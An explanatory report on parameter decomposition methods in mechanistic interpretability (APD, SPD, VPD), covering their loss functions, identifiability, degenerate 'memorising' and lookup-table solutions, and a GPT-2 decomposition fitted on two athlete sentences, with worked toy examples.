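# Degenerate solutions when a neural network is decomposed from few examples, and whether the recovered mechanism is identifiable

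## How parameter decomposition works and what makes a mechanism identifiable

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a trained neural network has learned. Most methods in that field start from the activations, the numbers a network computes for each input, but parameter decomposition starts from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of small parts, such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Those few parts are a candidate for the mechanism by which the network handles that input.

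Decomposing everything a language model can do takes a great deal of computation, so researchers have a reason to try it on a handful of inputs instead. But so few inputs constrain the decomposition only weakly, and the fitting procedure can find parts that reproduce the network's outputs on those inputs but have nothing to do with how the network produces them. A decomposition that scores well on its losses without describing the network's computation is a degenerate solution.

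### Weights, rank-1 matrices and ablation

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers called the activation vector $x$, by a weight matrix $W$ and usually adds a constant vector. The result often goes through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

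The smallest useful piece of a weight matrix is a rank-1 matrix, which one builds from two vectors as $UV^\top$. Applied to an input it gives

$$(UV^\top)x = U\,(V^\top x).$$

A rank-1 matrix $UV^\top$ multiplies $U$ by the number $V^\top x$, which measures how far the input $x$ points along $V$. Its output therefore depends on only one direction of the input and always lies along $U$. Parameter decomposition aims to find a set of these matrices, called subcomponents, whose sum approximates the weight matrix, so that $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$.

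There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, and choosing among them is hard. The introductory paper *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives the example of a small network with five input features and a hidden layer of two dimensions. This network is called a "toy model of superposition" because it represents more features than its hidden layer has dimensions. Its first matrix has rank 2, so it can be written as the sum of two rank-1 matrices, but most inputs then need both. Five rank-1 matrices, one per column, also add up to the same matrix, and an input with one active feature needs only one of them because the other four act only on features that are zero in that input. The five-part version is the better description if networks use few of their mechanisms at a time, as parameter decomposition assumes.

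Ablation tests whether an input needs a subcomponent by switching the subcomponent off and checking whether the output changes. Partial ablation multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ between 0 and 1, so the weight matrix becomes $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^\top$. Ablating a subcomponent doesn't change the output if the input has no component along $V_c$, since the subcomponent then contributes zero, or if later layers remove its effect.

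"Leaves the output alone" needs a measure. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The usual measure of how far an altered distribution $Q$ lies from the original $P$ is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

which is zero when the two are equal. If the original network gives two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablated one gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.37. For toy networks whose outputs are plain numbers, mean squared error does the same job.

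### One training step

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) finds the subcomponents by gradient descent. In the version described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), the original weights stay frozen, and training changes only the vectors $U$ and $V$ in each subcomponent and one very small MLP per subcomponent. The MLP predicts the subcomponent's causal importance $g$, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the subcomponent must stay on for a given input.

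1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs. Keep its outputs and the activations $a^l$ that arrive at each weight matrix $l$.
2. For each subcomponent, compute $V^\top a^l$, feed that one number to the subcomponent's MLP, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is $g$. (In practice the clipping leaks slightly at the ends, so that gradients do not vanish there.)
3. For each subcomponent, draw a random number $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set the mask to $m = g + (1-g)\,r$. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on. One with importance 0 ends up anywhere between off and on.
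4. Put the masked subcomponents in place of the original matrices, run the network again on the same batch, and compare the two sets of outputs.
5. Do the same with only one matrix masked at a time.
6. Add up the losses and adjust the vectors and the small MLPs to reduce them.

There are four losses. The faithfulness loss measures how far the subcomponents are from summing to the original weights:

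$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\Big(W^l_{i,j} - \sum_{c} U^l_{i,c}V^l_{c,j}\Big)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. It is there to exclude sets of parts that behave like the network without adding up to it. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so matching the behaviour alone would not tie the parts to this particular network.

The minimality loss is the total causal importance on an input, with an exponent $p > 0$:

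$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{c}\big|g^l_c(x)\big|^p.$$

Without this loss, the small MLPs could output 1 for every subcomponent. Every mask would then equal 1 and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the decomposition would not show which parts of the network are needed for a given input. The weight on this loss takes some judgement. In one of the toy networks in the SPD paper, several subcomponents responded to the same input feature when the weight was too low, and too high a weight pushed importances well below 1 and made the reconstruction worse.

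The stochastic reconstruction loss compares the masked network with the original over $S$ random draws of the masks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\big(f(x\,|\,W'(x,r^{(s)})),\; f(x\,|\,W)\big).$$

Here $f(x|W)$ is the network's output, $W'$ stands for the masked matrices, and $D$ is the KL divergence or the squared error. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per step was enough for their toy networks.

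Masks are random because simply switching off parts with low importance would let a fake decomposition achieve a low loss. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* illustrates this with a constructed decomposition of the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. A genuine decomposition has two rank-1 parts and needs both on nearly every input. The fake one has many parts $uu^\top$, whose directions $u$ are spread around a circle, and uses the importance predictions to switch on only the part whose direction is closest to the input. This gives roughly the right output with one active part instead of two, so the minimality loss is lower. These parts do not sum to the identity matrix, but filler parts that never switch on can make up the difference.

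Eight evenly spaced spokes sum to four times the identity, so the filler has to be minus three times the identity. For an input of length 1 along one spoke, the output is correctly 1 when that spoke is on and everything else is off. Now suppose the random masks are 0.2 for the seven other spokes and 0.9 for the filler. The output is $1 + 0.2\cdot 3 - 0.9\cdot 3 = -1.1$, which points the wrong way, and the reconstruction loss is large. If all the unneeded parts had the same mask value, the spokes and the filler would cancel and the fake would pass, so the protection comes from drawing each mask independently.

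The layerwise reconstruction loss applies the same comparison with one matrix masked at a time, still measured at the network's final output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\big(f(x\,|\,W_{[l,s]}),\; f(x\,|\,W)\big).$$

Here $W_{[l,s]}$ is the original set of $L$ matrices with only the $l$-th replaced by its masked version, under the $s$-th random draw. This loss masks one matrix at a time to reduce the noise in the training signal that comes from masking every subcomponent at random. It should not substantially change which decomposition is best, so it rules out few decompositions that the stochastic loss allows. The paper's formula keeps the other matrices at their original weights, while its pseudocode builds them from unmasked subcomponents. The two agree once the subcomponents sum to the original weights, but can differ before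 that. A later variant, the partial reconstruction loss, replaces a random subset of layers instead of one.

The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}$, with the weights $\beta$ left to the researcher.

### Three methods and the models they have reached

This line of work began in January 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) set three requirements, which later versions kept: the parts should sum to the original weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be simple. Each of APD's parts was as large as the whole network, so memory was immediately a problem. APD used gradients to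 estimate each part's influence on an input and kept the top $k$ parts, so the results depended heavily on a good choice of $k$, which had to be made in advance. SPD followed in June 2025 with rank-1 subcomponents, learned importances and random masks. It decomposed the toy networks that APD had managed and some that APD had not, the largest of them with 51 neurons across three layers.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues introduced the adversarial version, VPD, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026). They added masks chosen to damage the output as much as possible, and a remainder component that holds whatever the subcomponents leave out of a weight matrix. They also penalized subcomponents that were active too often, because they had seen signs of single subcomponents doing two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed strongly along $V$ and another when it pointed strongly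 the opposite way.

VPD was the first of the three to decompose a full language model, a small one with four blocks and about 67 million parameters. The decomposition covers only the 24 weight matrices outside the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. These matrices hold about 28 million parameters. Training started with 38,912 subcomponents and left 9,972 in use, of which an average of 205 are active at each position in a text.

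In July 2026, the four-block model was still the largest with a decomposition fitted to its full range of data, according to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026). The largest model Vigouroux and Sharkey worked on had 12 blocks and 85 million parameters outside the embedding, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, but they decomposed only what it does on a few chosen inputs. For the four-block model, a similarly restricted decomposition, which extracted the parts that process CSS, the language of web-page styling, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

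Opinions differ slightly on how close the full version is to working on large models. The forum post announcing VPD, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Vigouroux and Sharkey, the second of whom also worked on VPD, say that frontier models are still several orders of magnitude away and that there is no known right answer to guide the engineering. As long as that gap remains, decomposing from few examples will look attractive, so it matters whether the result is meaningful.

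### What it takes to have found the mechanism

Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data and modelling assumptions allow only one value for its parameters. If every measurement depends only on the sum of two unknowns, for example, no number of measurements will separate them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation of a neural network as identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. The paper defines two explanations as conflicting if they explain the same behaviour and simplify in the same way, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

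In parameter decomposition, a mechanism is identifiable if the data and the stated criteria determine it uniquely, up to differences that do not matter. Otherwise it is underdetermined. Doubling $U$ and halving $V$, for example, does not matter because the subcomponent stays the same. Similarly, any two perpendicular directions give rank-1 parts that sum to the identity matrix, and SPD's choice of pair is arbitrary. But both parts are active on almost every input, and a researcher who groups them recovers the same matrix each time.

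*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines underdetermination as the case where incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well, so that only further assumptions can decide between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes. In underspecification, the observations are too weak to choose between explanations, and the remedy is to narrow the class of admissible explanations, as a minimality penalty does. In overdetermination, the network contains several pathways that would each suffice for the behaviour, and the remedy is to intervene on the network in more varied ways. A decomposition from few examples can suffer from both. When the cause is a shortage of inputs, adding more inputs is another remedy besides adding assumptions.

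(The word "degenerate" has another sense in this literature, unrelated to degenerate solutions. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a network degenerate when many different settings of its weights implement the same function, so that one can move through weight space in some directions without changing the loss. In an attention head, for instance, only the product of the value matrix and the output matrix affects the result, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. That is a property of the network. A degenerate solution is a fault in a description of it.)

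A claim to have found a mechanism bundles together several claims that can fail separately:

- Does the decomposition reproduce the network's outputs on the inputs used to fit it?
- Does it compute those outputs in the way the network does?
- Does it still hold on other inputs?
- Is it the only decomposition that passes?

Matching the outputs is the easiest to measure. The VPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues reports the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the actual next token. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The subcomponents have a loss of 2.72 with all of them on and the remainder left out, 2.84 under random masks, and 3.02 when only those with importance above 0.5 stay on. The paper treats good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition, and the wheel of spokes shows why it is not sufficient.

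Mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that the parts compute the output the way the network does, is harder to observe. In toy networks, researchers often know the right answer beforehand. Braun and colleagues sometimes also trained their parts to match the activations in the middle of the network, because different computations can produce the same outputs. SPD and VPD test faithfulness indirectly, by requiring that the supposedly unneeded parts can be ablated in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. Suppose two parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all unneeded parts at once would pass them as unneeded. Removing only one does change the output, so under the stricter rule both count as important. The rule covers infinitely many combinations, so researchers can test only some of them, and a decomposition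 that passes may still fail on a combination they didn't try.

A small sample causes the most trouble on inputs outside the fitted set, because the data can't constrain directions they don't span. Suppose a matrix takes vectors of 768 numbers, the width of the four-block model, and the data consist of ten token positions. The ten activation vectors span at most ten dimensions, leaving at least 758 unconstrained. If $w$ is perpendicular to all ten vectors, a subcomponent's $V$ can be replaced with $V + w$ without changing its behavior on the data. Since $w^\top a = 0$ for every activation $a$ in the data, the subcomponent reads the same number as before, writes the same output and receives the same importance.

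Changing the sum of the parts by $Uw^\top$ would raise the faithfulness loss, but adding one more subcomponent, $-Uw^\top$, restores the sum. Its output is zero at all ten positions, so its importance can be zero and masking it makes no difference, which means random masks cannot expose it as filler. The argument is exact for the layerwise loss and also holds for the stochastic loss as long as the masked runs do not push activations out of the ten-dimensional span. On a new input with a component along $w$, ablating either part can have almost any effect. Vigouroux and Sharkey give this as their reason for including ordinary text alongside the inputs they want to explain.

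Uniqueness is the most demanding of the four, and a disagreement between two decompositions does not settle whether it holds. The *Dead Salmons* paper distinguishes non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, from estimation error, where the answer varies with the random seed, the dataset or the method's settings. In a toy network with 100 input features and 50 neurons, APD split the matrix that leads out of the neurons into 100 components, roughly one for each feature, while SPD found a single component of rank 50 that is active on every input. The researchers had not been sure beforehand which decomposition was right. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the difference to a poor choice of $k$ in the APD run. If so, this was estimation error, and the matrix may well have one correct decomposition. Showing that it does not would require two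 incompatible decompositions that score equally well on the same criteria.

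## GPT-2 decomposed on two sentences

In late 2025, two independent researchers applied SPD, a parameter decomposition method, to the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs Smith (2025) used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model predicts the last word of both correctly. They wanted to study how a model handles a few particular inputs without decomposing everything else it can do. They ran into a degenerate solution and added two losses to discourage it.

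### Settings

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks and 768-dimensional activation vectors. Christensen and Riggs Smith gave each decomposed matrix 768 subcomponents and trained for 20,000 steps with a batch size of two, so every step used the whole dataset. They compared the outputs at every token, so the subcomponents also had to reproduce GPT-2's predictions after "Tiger" or "plays the".

Besides the four SPD losses, they used a plain reconstruction loss that sets each mask exactly to its causal importance, which gives a less noisy training signal than random masks. They also used two partial reconstruction losses to address the degenerate solution. The table gives the loss weights for GPT-2 and for a toy model they decomposed in the same paper.

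| Loss | GPT-2, two sentences | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Reconstruction, masks equal to importances | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reconstruction, random masks | 0.1 | 1 |
| Layerwise reconstruction, random masks | 0.1 | 1 |
| Partial reconstruction, masks equal to importances | 10 | not used |
| Partial reconstruction, random masks | 10 | not used |
| Minimality | 0.05 | 0.02 |

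In the GPT-2 run, each partial loss has a hundred times the weight of any other reconstruction loss. The exponent $p$ in the minimality loss falls from 0.9 to 0.1 during training. An importance of 0.5 adds about 0.54 to this loss at the start and 0.93 at the end, so by then the loss is roughly the number of subcomponents with nonzero importance.

Christensen and Riggs Smith also changed how SPD predicts causal importance. In SPD, each subcomponent's small MLP takes a single number as input, so it assigns the same importance to any two tokens that produce that number. But in a phrase like "the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what comes next. They put a small attention layer before the MLPs so that importance could depend on the rest of the text. They used this version on the toy model, but for GPT-2 they used a simpler one in which each MLP takes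 the whole activation vector at its own token as input.

They probably decomposed both the attention and MLP matrices in all 12 blocks, but the paper doesn't list which matrices they decomposed. The three subcomponents they discuss in detail are in the MLP of the first block. A footnote notes that an attention layer still operates when none of its query and key subcomponents are active, spreading its attention evenly over the tokens. This caveat would be pointless if they had left the attention matrices whole. They also compare the number of active subcomponents with "the whole model", which suggests that the decomposition covered every block.

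Later papers describe the experiment differently. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues mention earlier work, apparently this experiment, that applied SPD to "parts of a larger model" and lacked crucial extra losses. The losses that VPD added were indeed missing, but the footnote on attention suggests that more than a few matrices were involved. Vigouroux and Sharkey write that Christensen and Riggs Smith ran "unmodified" parameter decomposition on isolated prompts. Taken literally, "unmodified" is wrong, because the partial losses carried most of the reconstruction weight, but the experiment did use the two sentences without any ordinary text.

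### How the last layer can cheat

A network as large as GPT-2 has far more machinery than it needs to process two sentences. Christensen and Riggs Smith point out that the decomposition can use the spare capacity to build new mechanisms. Suppose the only sentence is "Tiger Woods plays golf". A handful of rank-1 parts in the last layer could write the direction for "golf" straight into the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to and that the model uses to make its prediction. The earlier layers would then seem unnecessary, and the minimality loss would push their causal importances to zero. The result is a degenerate solution called a memorising solution, which writes the right outputs for the inputs it was fitted to.

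They report that this often appeared as an imbalance, with the last layer keeping more subcomponents active than it should need while the other layers became very sparse. They give no counts per layer, so it is hard to tell how extreme the imbalance was.

Parameter faithfulness doesn't prevent this, even though GPT-2's own weights contain no such shortcut. As with the wheel of spokes, filler parts marked as unneeded can cancel whatever the shortcut parts add to the weights. The faithfulness loss is then exactly zero, so even multiplying it by a million has no effect.

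The GPT-2 run left slightly less room for degenerate solutions than it seems. Each matrix had as many subcomponents as its highest possible rank, so a full-rank matrix could only be reproduced by summing all of them, but this is a weak constraint. The two sentences contain about fifteen tokens, which fix roughly fifteen numbers in a degenerate subcomponent's input direction. Requiring the subcomponents to sum exactly to the matrix fixes about one more, which leaves hundreds free.

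A two-layer network constructed for this report shows how the trick works. On the only input in the dataset, the last layer receives the numbers 1 and 3, the second of which was written by the upstream layer. Its weights are $(0, 2)$, so it ignores the first number, doubles the second and outputs 6.

An honest decomposition needs two parts, the upstream part that writes the 3 and the last-layer part $(0, 2)$. The cheating one uses the last-layer part $(6, 0)$, which multiplies the constant 1 by 6. To restore the original weights it adds the filler part

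$$(0, 2) - (6, 0) = (-6, 2).$$

It marks both the filler and the upstream part as unneeded, so its total causal importance is 1 instead of 2. Let $u$ be the mask on the upstream part and $m$ the mask on the filler. The second number reaching the last layer is then $3u$, and the output is

$$6 + m\,(-6 + 2\cdot 3u) = 6 - 6m(1-u).$$

| Test | $u$ | $m$ | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts on | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
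| Both unneeded parts off | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Upstream original, filler off | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Random masks, on average | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Upstream off, last layer original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Switching off everything that the decomposition calls unneeded leaves the output at 6, so that test passes. The cheat shows only when the upstream part is weakened while the filler is still on. Random masks do produce such cases, but mostly mild ones. With $u$ and $m$ uniform between 0 and 1, the average of $6m(1-u)$ is $6 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 1.5$, a quarter of the worst error. Only one draw in a hundred has $u$ below 0.1 and $m$ above 0.9. (Adversarial ablation would lead straight to the last row.)

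Whether the cheating solution has the lower total loss then depends on how the losses are weighted. Random masks add 4 to its squared error on average, while its causal importance is lower by 1. In this small network, it therefore has the lower total loss only if minimality is weighted more than four times as heavily as reconstruction.

Adding layers makes the cheat more advantageous. Suppose eleven upstream layers each write $3/11$ into the second number, so the total is still 3. The cheat in the last layer then makes eleven upstream parts unnecessary, which reduces total causal importance by 11. The average squared error under random masks is about 3.1, slightly lower than before, so the cheat lowers the total loss once minimality has about 0.3 times the weight of reconstruction.

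### Replacing a random subset of layers

The last row of the table suggests the remedy: test the upstream parts against the original last layer. The partial reconstruction losses of Christensen and Riggs Smith do this by choosing a random set $\mathcal{M}$ of layers, replacing only those with masked subcomponents and leaving the others at their original weights. In one version, each mask equals its causal importance:

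$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon-partial}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x\,|\,W_{[\mathcal{M},\,g]}),\; f(x\,|\,W)\big).$$

The other version draws the masks at random, as SPD does, and averages over $S$ draws:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic-recon-partial}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x\,|\,W_{[\mathcal{M}^{(s)},\,r^{(s)}]}),\; f(x\,|\,W)\big).$$

Here $W_{[\mathcal{M},\,g]}$ is the original network with the layers in $\mathcal{M}$ replaced by subcomponents masked at their importances $g$, and $r$ denotes the random numbers used to generate the random masks. Both losses discourage a cheating layer in two ways. On some steps, the original weights replace that layer. On others, it runs alongside original layers, and its invented output may be incompatible with theirs.

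The two-layer example has three possible sets $\mathcal{M}$ of layers to replace. The cheat still outputs 6 if $\mathcal{M}$ contains the last layer, alone or with the upstream layer, but its output drops to 0 if $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the upstream layer. That one set is enough to expose the cheat, because the loss has a large weight and training draws new sets throughout.

The layerwise loss in SPD already replaces one layer at a time and would also detect the two-layer cheat, but it is weaker in deep networks. With eleven upstream layers, switching off the part in any one of them changes the output by only $6/11$, or about 0.55. The squared error, averaged over the twelve choices of layer, is 0.27, compared with 18 in the two-layer network. If each layer instead has an even chance of being in $\mathcal{M}$, the last layer keeps its original weights half the time, and in those cases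 about half of the upstream parts are off together. Over all choices of $\mathcal{M}$, the average squared error is about 4.9, roughly eighteen times the layerwise figure. KL divergence behaves much like squared error when changes are small, so similar arithmetic should hold for a language model in which many layers each contribute a small part of the effect. It doesn't hold for a layer that the model cannot do without, since removing that layer alone has a large effect.

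The partial losses force the decomposition to keep the upstream part on, but with that part on, the last-layer part $(6, 0)$ has exactly the same loss as the genuine $(0, 2)$. Both give 6 in every test, because the filler $(-6, 2)$ outputs zero whenever the second number is 3. No reconstruction loss on this single input can distinguish them, though they would behave differently on other inputs. So the partial losses can restore the earlier layers' computation without determining what the last layer reads.

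VPD later used a similar loss for a different reason. The layerwise loss needs a separate run of the network for every matrix, which takes a lot of compute in a language model, so Bushnaq and colleagues combined it with the loss that masks all the matrices at once. For each position in a text, they draw a number between 1 and the number of matrices and mask that many randomly chosen matrices. A single run can then test any number of matrices, from one to all of them.

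Christensen and Riggs Smith say that the partial losses severely limit the room for cheating, but they report no GPT-2 run without these losses and no second run from a different random start. Their argument for the partial losses is good, but it rests on reasoning and their experience in training, so a reader cannot check how much the losses helped with GPT-2.

### Suppressing the subcomponents for each athlete

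The final decomposition had 96 active subcomponents across both sentences, which Christensen and Riggs Smith describe as a 99% reduction from the whole model. If they decomposed all four weight matrices in each of GPT-2's 12 blocks, they started with 36,864 subcomponents, and 96 is about a quarter of one percent of that. The same 96 also reproduce the predictions after all the other tokens, so the count isn't the size of a circuit for "Tiger Woods plays golf" alone. Christensen and Riggs Smith decline to compare it with the results of pruning methods, because an attention layer with no active query and key subcomponents still passes information along.

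Three of the 96 stood out. In the MLP of the first block, two subcomponents were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant" (GPT-2 splits "Kobe" in two), and one was active only on "Woods". To find out whether the original network relies on them, Christensen and Riggs Smith removed the corresponding directions from GPT-2's own weights. With $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ as the subcomponent's output and input directions, scaled to length 1, the edit for a single subcomponent is

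$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat u^\top W \hat v)\,\hat u\,\hat v^\top.$$

The number in brackets measures how strongly the original matrix turns input along $\hat v$ into output along $\hat u$. The edit removes only that amount, regardless of the subcomponent's size, which makes it a better test than subtracting the subcomponent. In the two-layer example, subtracting the cheating part $(6, 0)$ from the last layer would lower the output from 6 to 0 and make the part look essential. The edit removes nothing for this part, because the original weight on the first number is zero. For the genuine part, it removes the whole weight of 2, and the output falls to 0. A part that mixes the two, such as $(3, 1)$, also gives 6 on this input, and the edit lowers the output to 4.8.

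In GPT-2, suppressing these directions greatly reduced the probability of the correct sport. Suppressing one direction was enough for Woods, but the largest drop for Bryant came from suppressing two, one for each of his names. Christensen and Riggs Smith suggest this is because "Kobe" is already strongly associated with basketball, while "Tiger" usually isn't a person's name. Each suppression mostly affected only the intended athlete. This is decent evidence against the crudest kind of degenerate solution, since suppressing a direction that GPT-2 did not use could not have had this effect.

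They also tried the suppressions on 100 factual sentences written by GPT-5, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris France" and "The sun is a star", to check that the edit wasn't overfitted to one example. They report that unrelated examples were largely unaffected. Most of the sentences they print have nothing to do with either athlete or either sport, so the check can show that the edit doesn't damage the model in general, but it provides much less evidence about whether the edit is specific to the link between an athlete and a sport.

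The edited model still completed a prompt that went from sport to athlete, "The most famous athlete in golf is", with "Tiger Woods". Christensen and Riggs Smith conclude that they had suppressed only the step from athlete to sport, which fits earlier findings that language models store such associations separately in each direction.

These tests leave another explanation open. The MLP in the first block works close to the raw tokens, and a subcomponent that is active only on "Woods" might carry general information about who the name refers to. Without it, the model would then lose its ability to predict any fact about Woods, including that he plays golf. The reversed prompt can't rule this out because the name appears only in the answer. Asking about his nationality, for example, would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper includes no such test.

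### Where the fact is stored

Christensen and Riggs Smith conclude from these results that some facts originate as early as the first MLP. This differs from influential work by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who used causal tracing to place facts nearer the middle of the network. Causal tracing corrupts the input so that the model no longer produces the answer, then restores the activations at one place to see how far the model recovers it.

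Christensen and Riggs Smith ran causal tracing on both sentences, and it identified the MLPs in the first six blocks (layers 0 to 5) as places where one could edit the fact. They consider this compatible with their own result that the association is already present after the first MLP, with attention probably carrying it to the end of the sentence after layer 5. Editing a layer in between can work even if that layer doesn't store the fact, because the edit can change the information as it passes through.

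To support this, they zeroed the output of one whole MLP at a time on the Bryant sentence. GPT-2 could still produce "basketball" without the layer where editing the fact works best, and they take this as conclusive proof that the fact isn't stored there. That seems too strong, because the experiment only shows that the model can do without that layer on this sentence. The layer might still hold one of several copies. Zeroing the first MLP did bring the probability of "basketball" to zero, but they rightly don't treat this as evidence for the location they propose, because removing that layer breaks the whole model.

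### A toy model with a known circuit

GPT-2 has no known answer to compare these results with. Christensen and Riggs Smith also decomposed a model small enough to know what to expect from it. It is a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs, and they trained it on random sequences of 64 tokens. In each sequence, a special token $s$ appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token $m$ that followed the first $s$.

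The model can solve this with an induction head, a well-studied circuit that continues a pattern by copying what followed it earlier. In the first layer, $m$ attends to the token before it and records that it follows an $s$. In the second layer, the final $s$ attends to $m$ and copies its identity.

SPD recovered both steps. It used one subcomponent in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices, one in each of the second layer's query and key matrices, and eleven in the second layer's value matrix. On average, about five of those eleven were active at $m$. Christensen and Riggs Smith think this value matrix needs more than one subcomponent because it has to carry enough information to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The subcomponents were active almost entirely at the positions where the circuit needs them. For instance, the first layer's value subcomponent was active only at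 the first $s$.

The first layer's key matrix appeared to line up each token with the position that follows it, so that $m$ could find its predecessor. To test this, they removed the position information from the query at $m$, and $m$'s attention to the first $s$ fell from 1.0 to 0.09, as expected under this account. SPD also needed fewer pieces than a simpler procedure that uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix into rank-1 pieces ordered by size, then discards small pieces as long as the output stays close enough.

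This success doesn't carry over directly to the GPT-2 experiment. The toy run used 100,000 steps with 1,024 sequences in each, and the right answer changed from one sequence to the next, so parts that wrote a fixed answer in the last layer would have failed almost every time. Even in the toy run, the decomposition matched the output without matching everything inside the model. The reconstruction loss was about 0.0001, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. One likely reason is that most positions in the first layer don't affect the final answer. The decomposition keeps no query subcomponent active at those positions, which makes attention there uniform regardless of what the original model did.

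## A decomposition that stores one component per input

Bushnaq and colleagues construct a degenerate solution from components that each write one fixed answer and switch off whenever a different input arrives. This is a counterexample to the argument of Christensen and Riggs Smith, who expect degenerate solutions to matter less on larger datasets because a component that writes one fixed answer would badly damage the output on every other example. Their argument holds only for components that stay on.

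For every input $x$ in the dataset, we can invent a component $\theta_x$ that gives the network's output for $x$ on its own. Its causal importance is 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. A final component equals the original weights minus all the invented ones and has importance 0 everywhere. The components sum to the original weights, each input needs only one of them, and the output is exact when all the others are off. We can build this decomposition without looking inside the network. It is a lookup table of the training data and is useless on inputs outside that data.

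A layer with two weights is enough to show the problem. Let the weights be $(1, 1)$, so the layer adds its two inputs. The dataset contains $a = (1, 0)$, with output 1, and $b = (1, 1)$, with output 2. The lookup table uses $\theta_a = (1, 0)$ and $\theta_b = (2, 0)$, which both ignore the second number, and the remainder is

$$(1, 1) - (1, 0) - (2, 0) = (-2, 1).$$

| Parts switched on besides the needed one | Output on $a$ (correct: 1) | Output on $b$ (correct: 2) |
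|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| The other input's component | 3 | 3 |
| The remainder | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

The lookup table passes when the unneeded parts are all off or all on, but fails in between. For example, switching on $\theta_b$ for input $a$ gives 3 instead of 1.

In a network this small, the lookup table has no advantage because the original weights already form a single rank-1 part. In a language model, it could greatly reduce the minimality loss. The four-block model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD uses an average of 205 subcomponents per token position. Two would be enough to store the answer for one position. One, in the last block's first MLP matrix, would make some neurons fire, and the other, in that block's second MLP matrix, would turn their activity into the vector the prediction requires.

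### Why every combination has to work

Researchers who explain a network one input at a time eventually want to put the explanations together. Suppose the components in a set $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$. The obvious explanation of both is the union of the two sets, which works only if the additions do no harm:

$$f(x_1\,|\,S_1) \approx f(x_1\,|\,S_1 \cup S_2) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2\,|\,S_2) \approx f(x_2\,|\,S_1 \cup S_2).$$

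In the lookup table, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ each give the correct output on their own input, but their union is $(3, 0)$, which incorrectly outputs 3 on both inputs. With the true parts $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, input $a$ needs only the first and input $b$ needs both, so the union is $(1, 1)$, which gives the correct output on each input.

A researcher may want to combine the explanations of any selection of inputs, so almost any other components could end up alongside $S_1$. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require every set that contains the needed components to be sufficient, so the unneeded components must be ablatable in any combination. This rule is slightly stricter than combining explanations requires, because it also covers sets that no union of explanations would produce. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future tests could concentrate on sums of the components that matter on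 other inputs in the same batch, which are the additions that unions produce.

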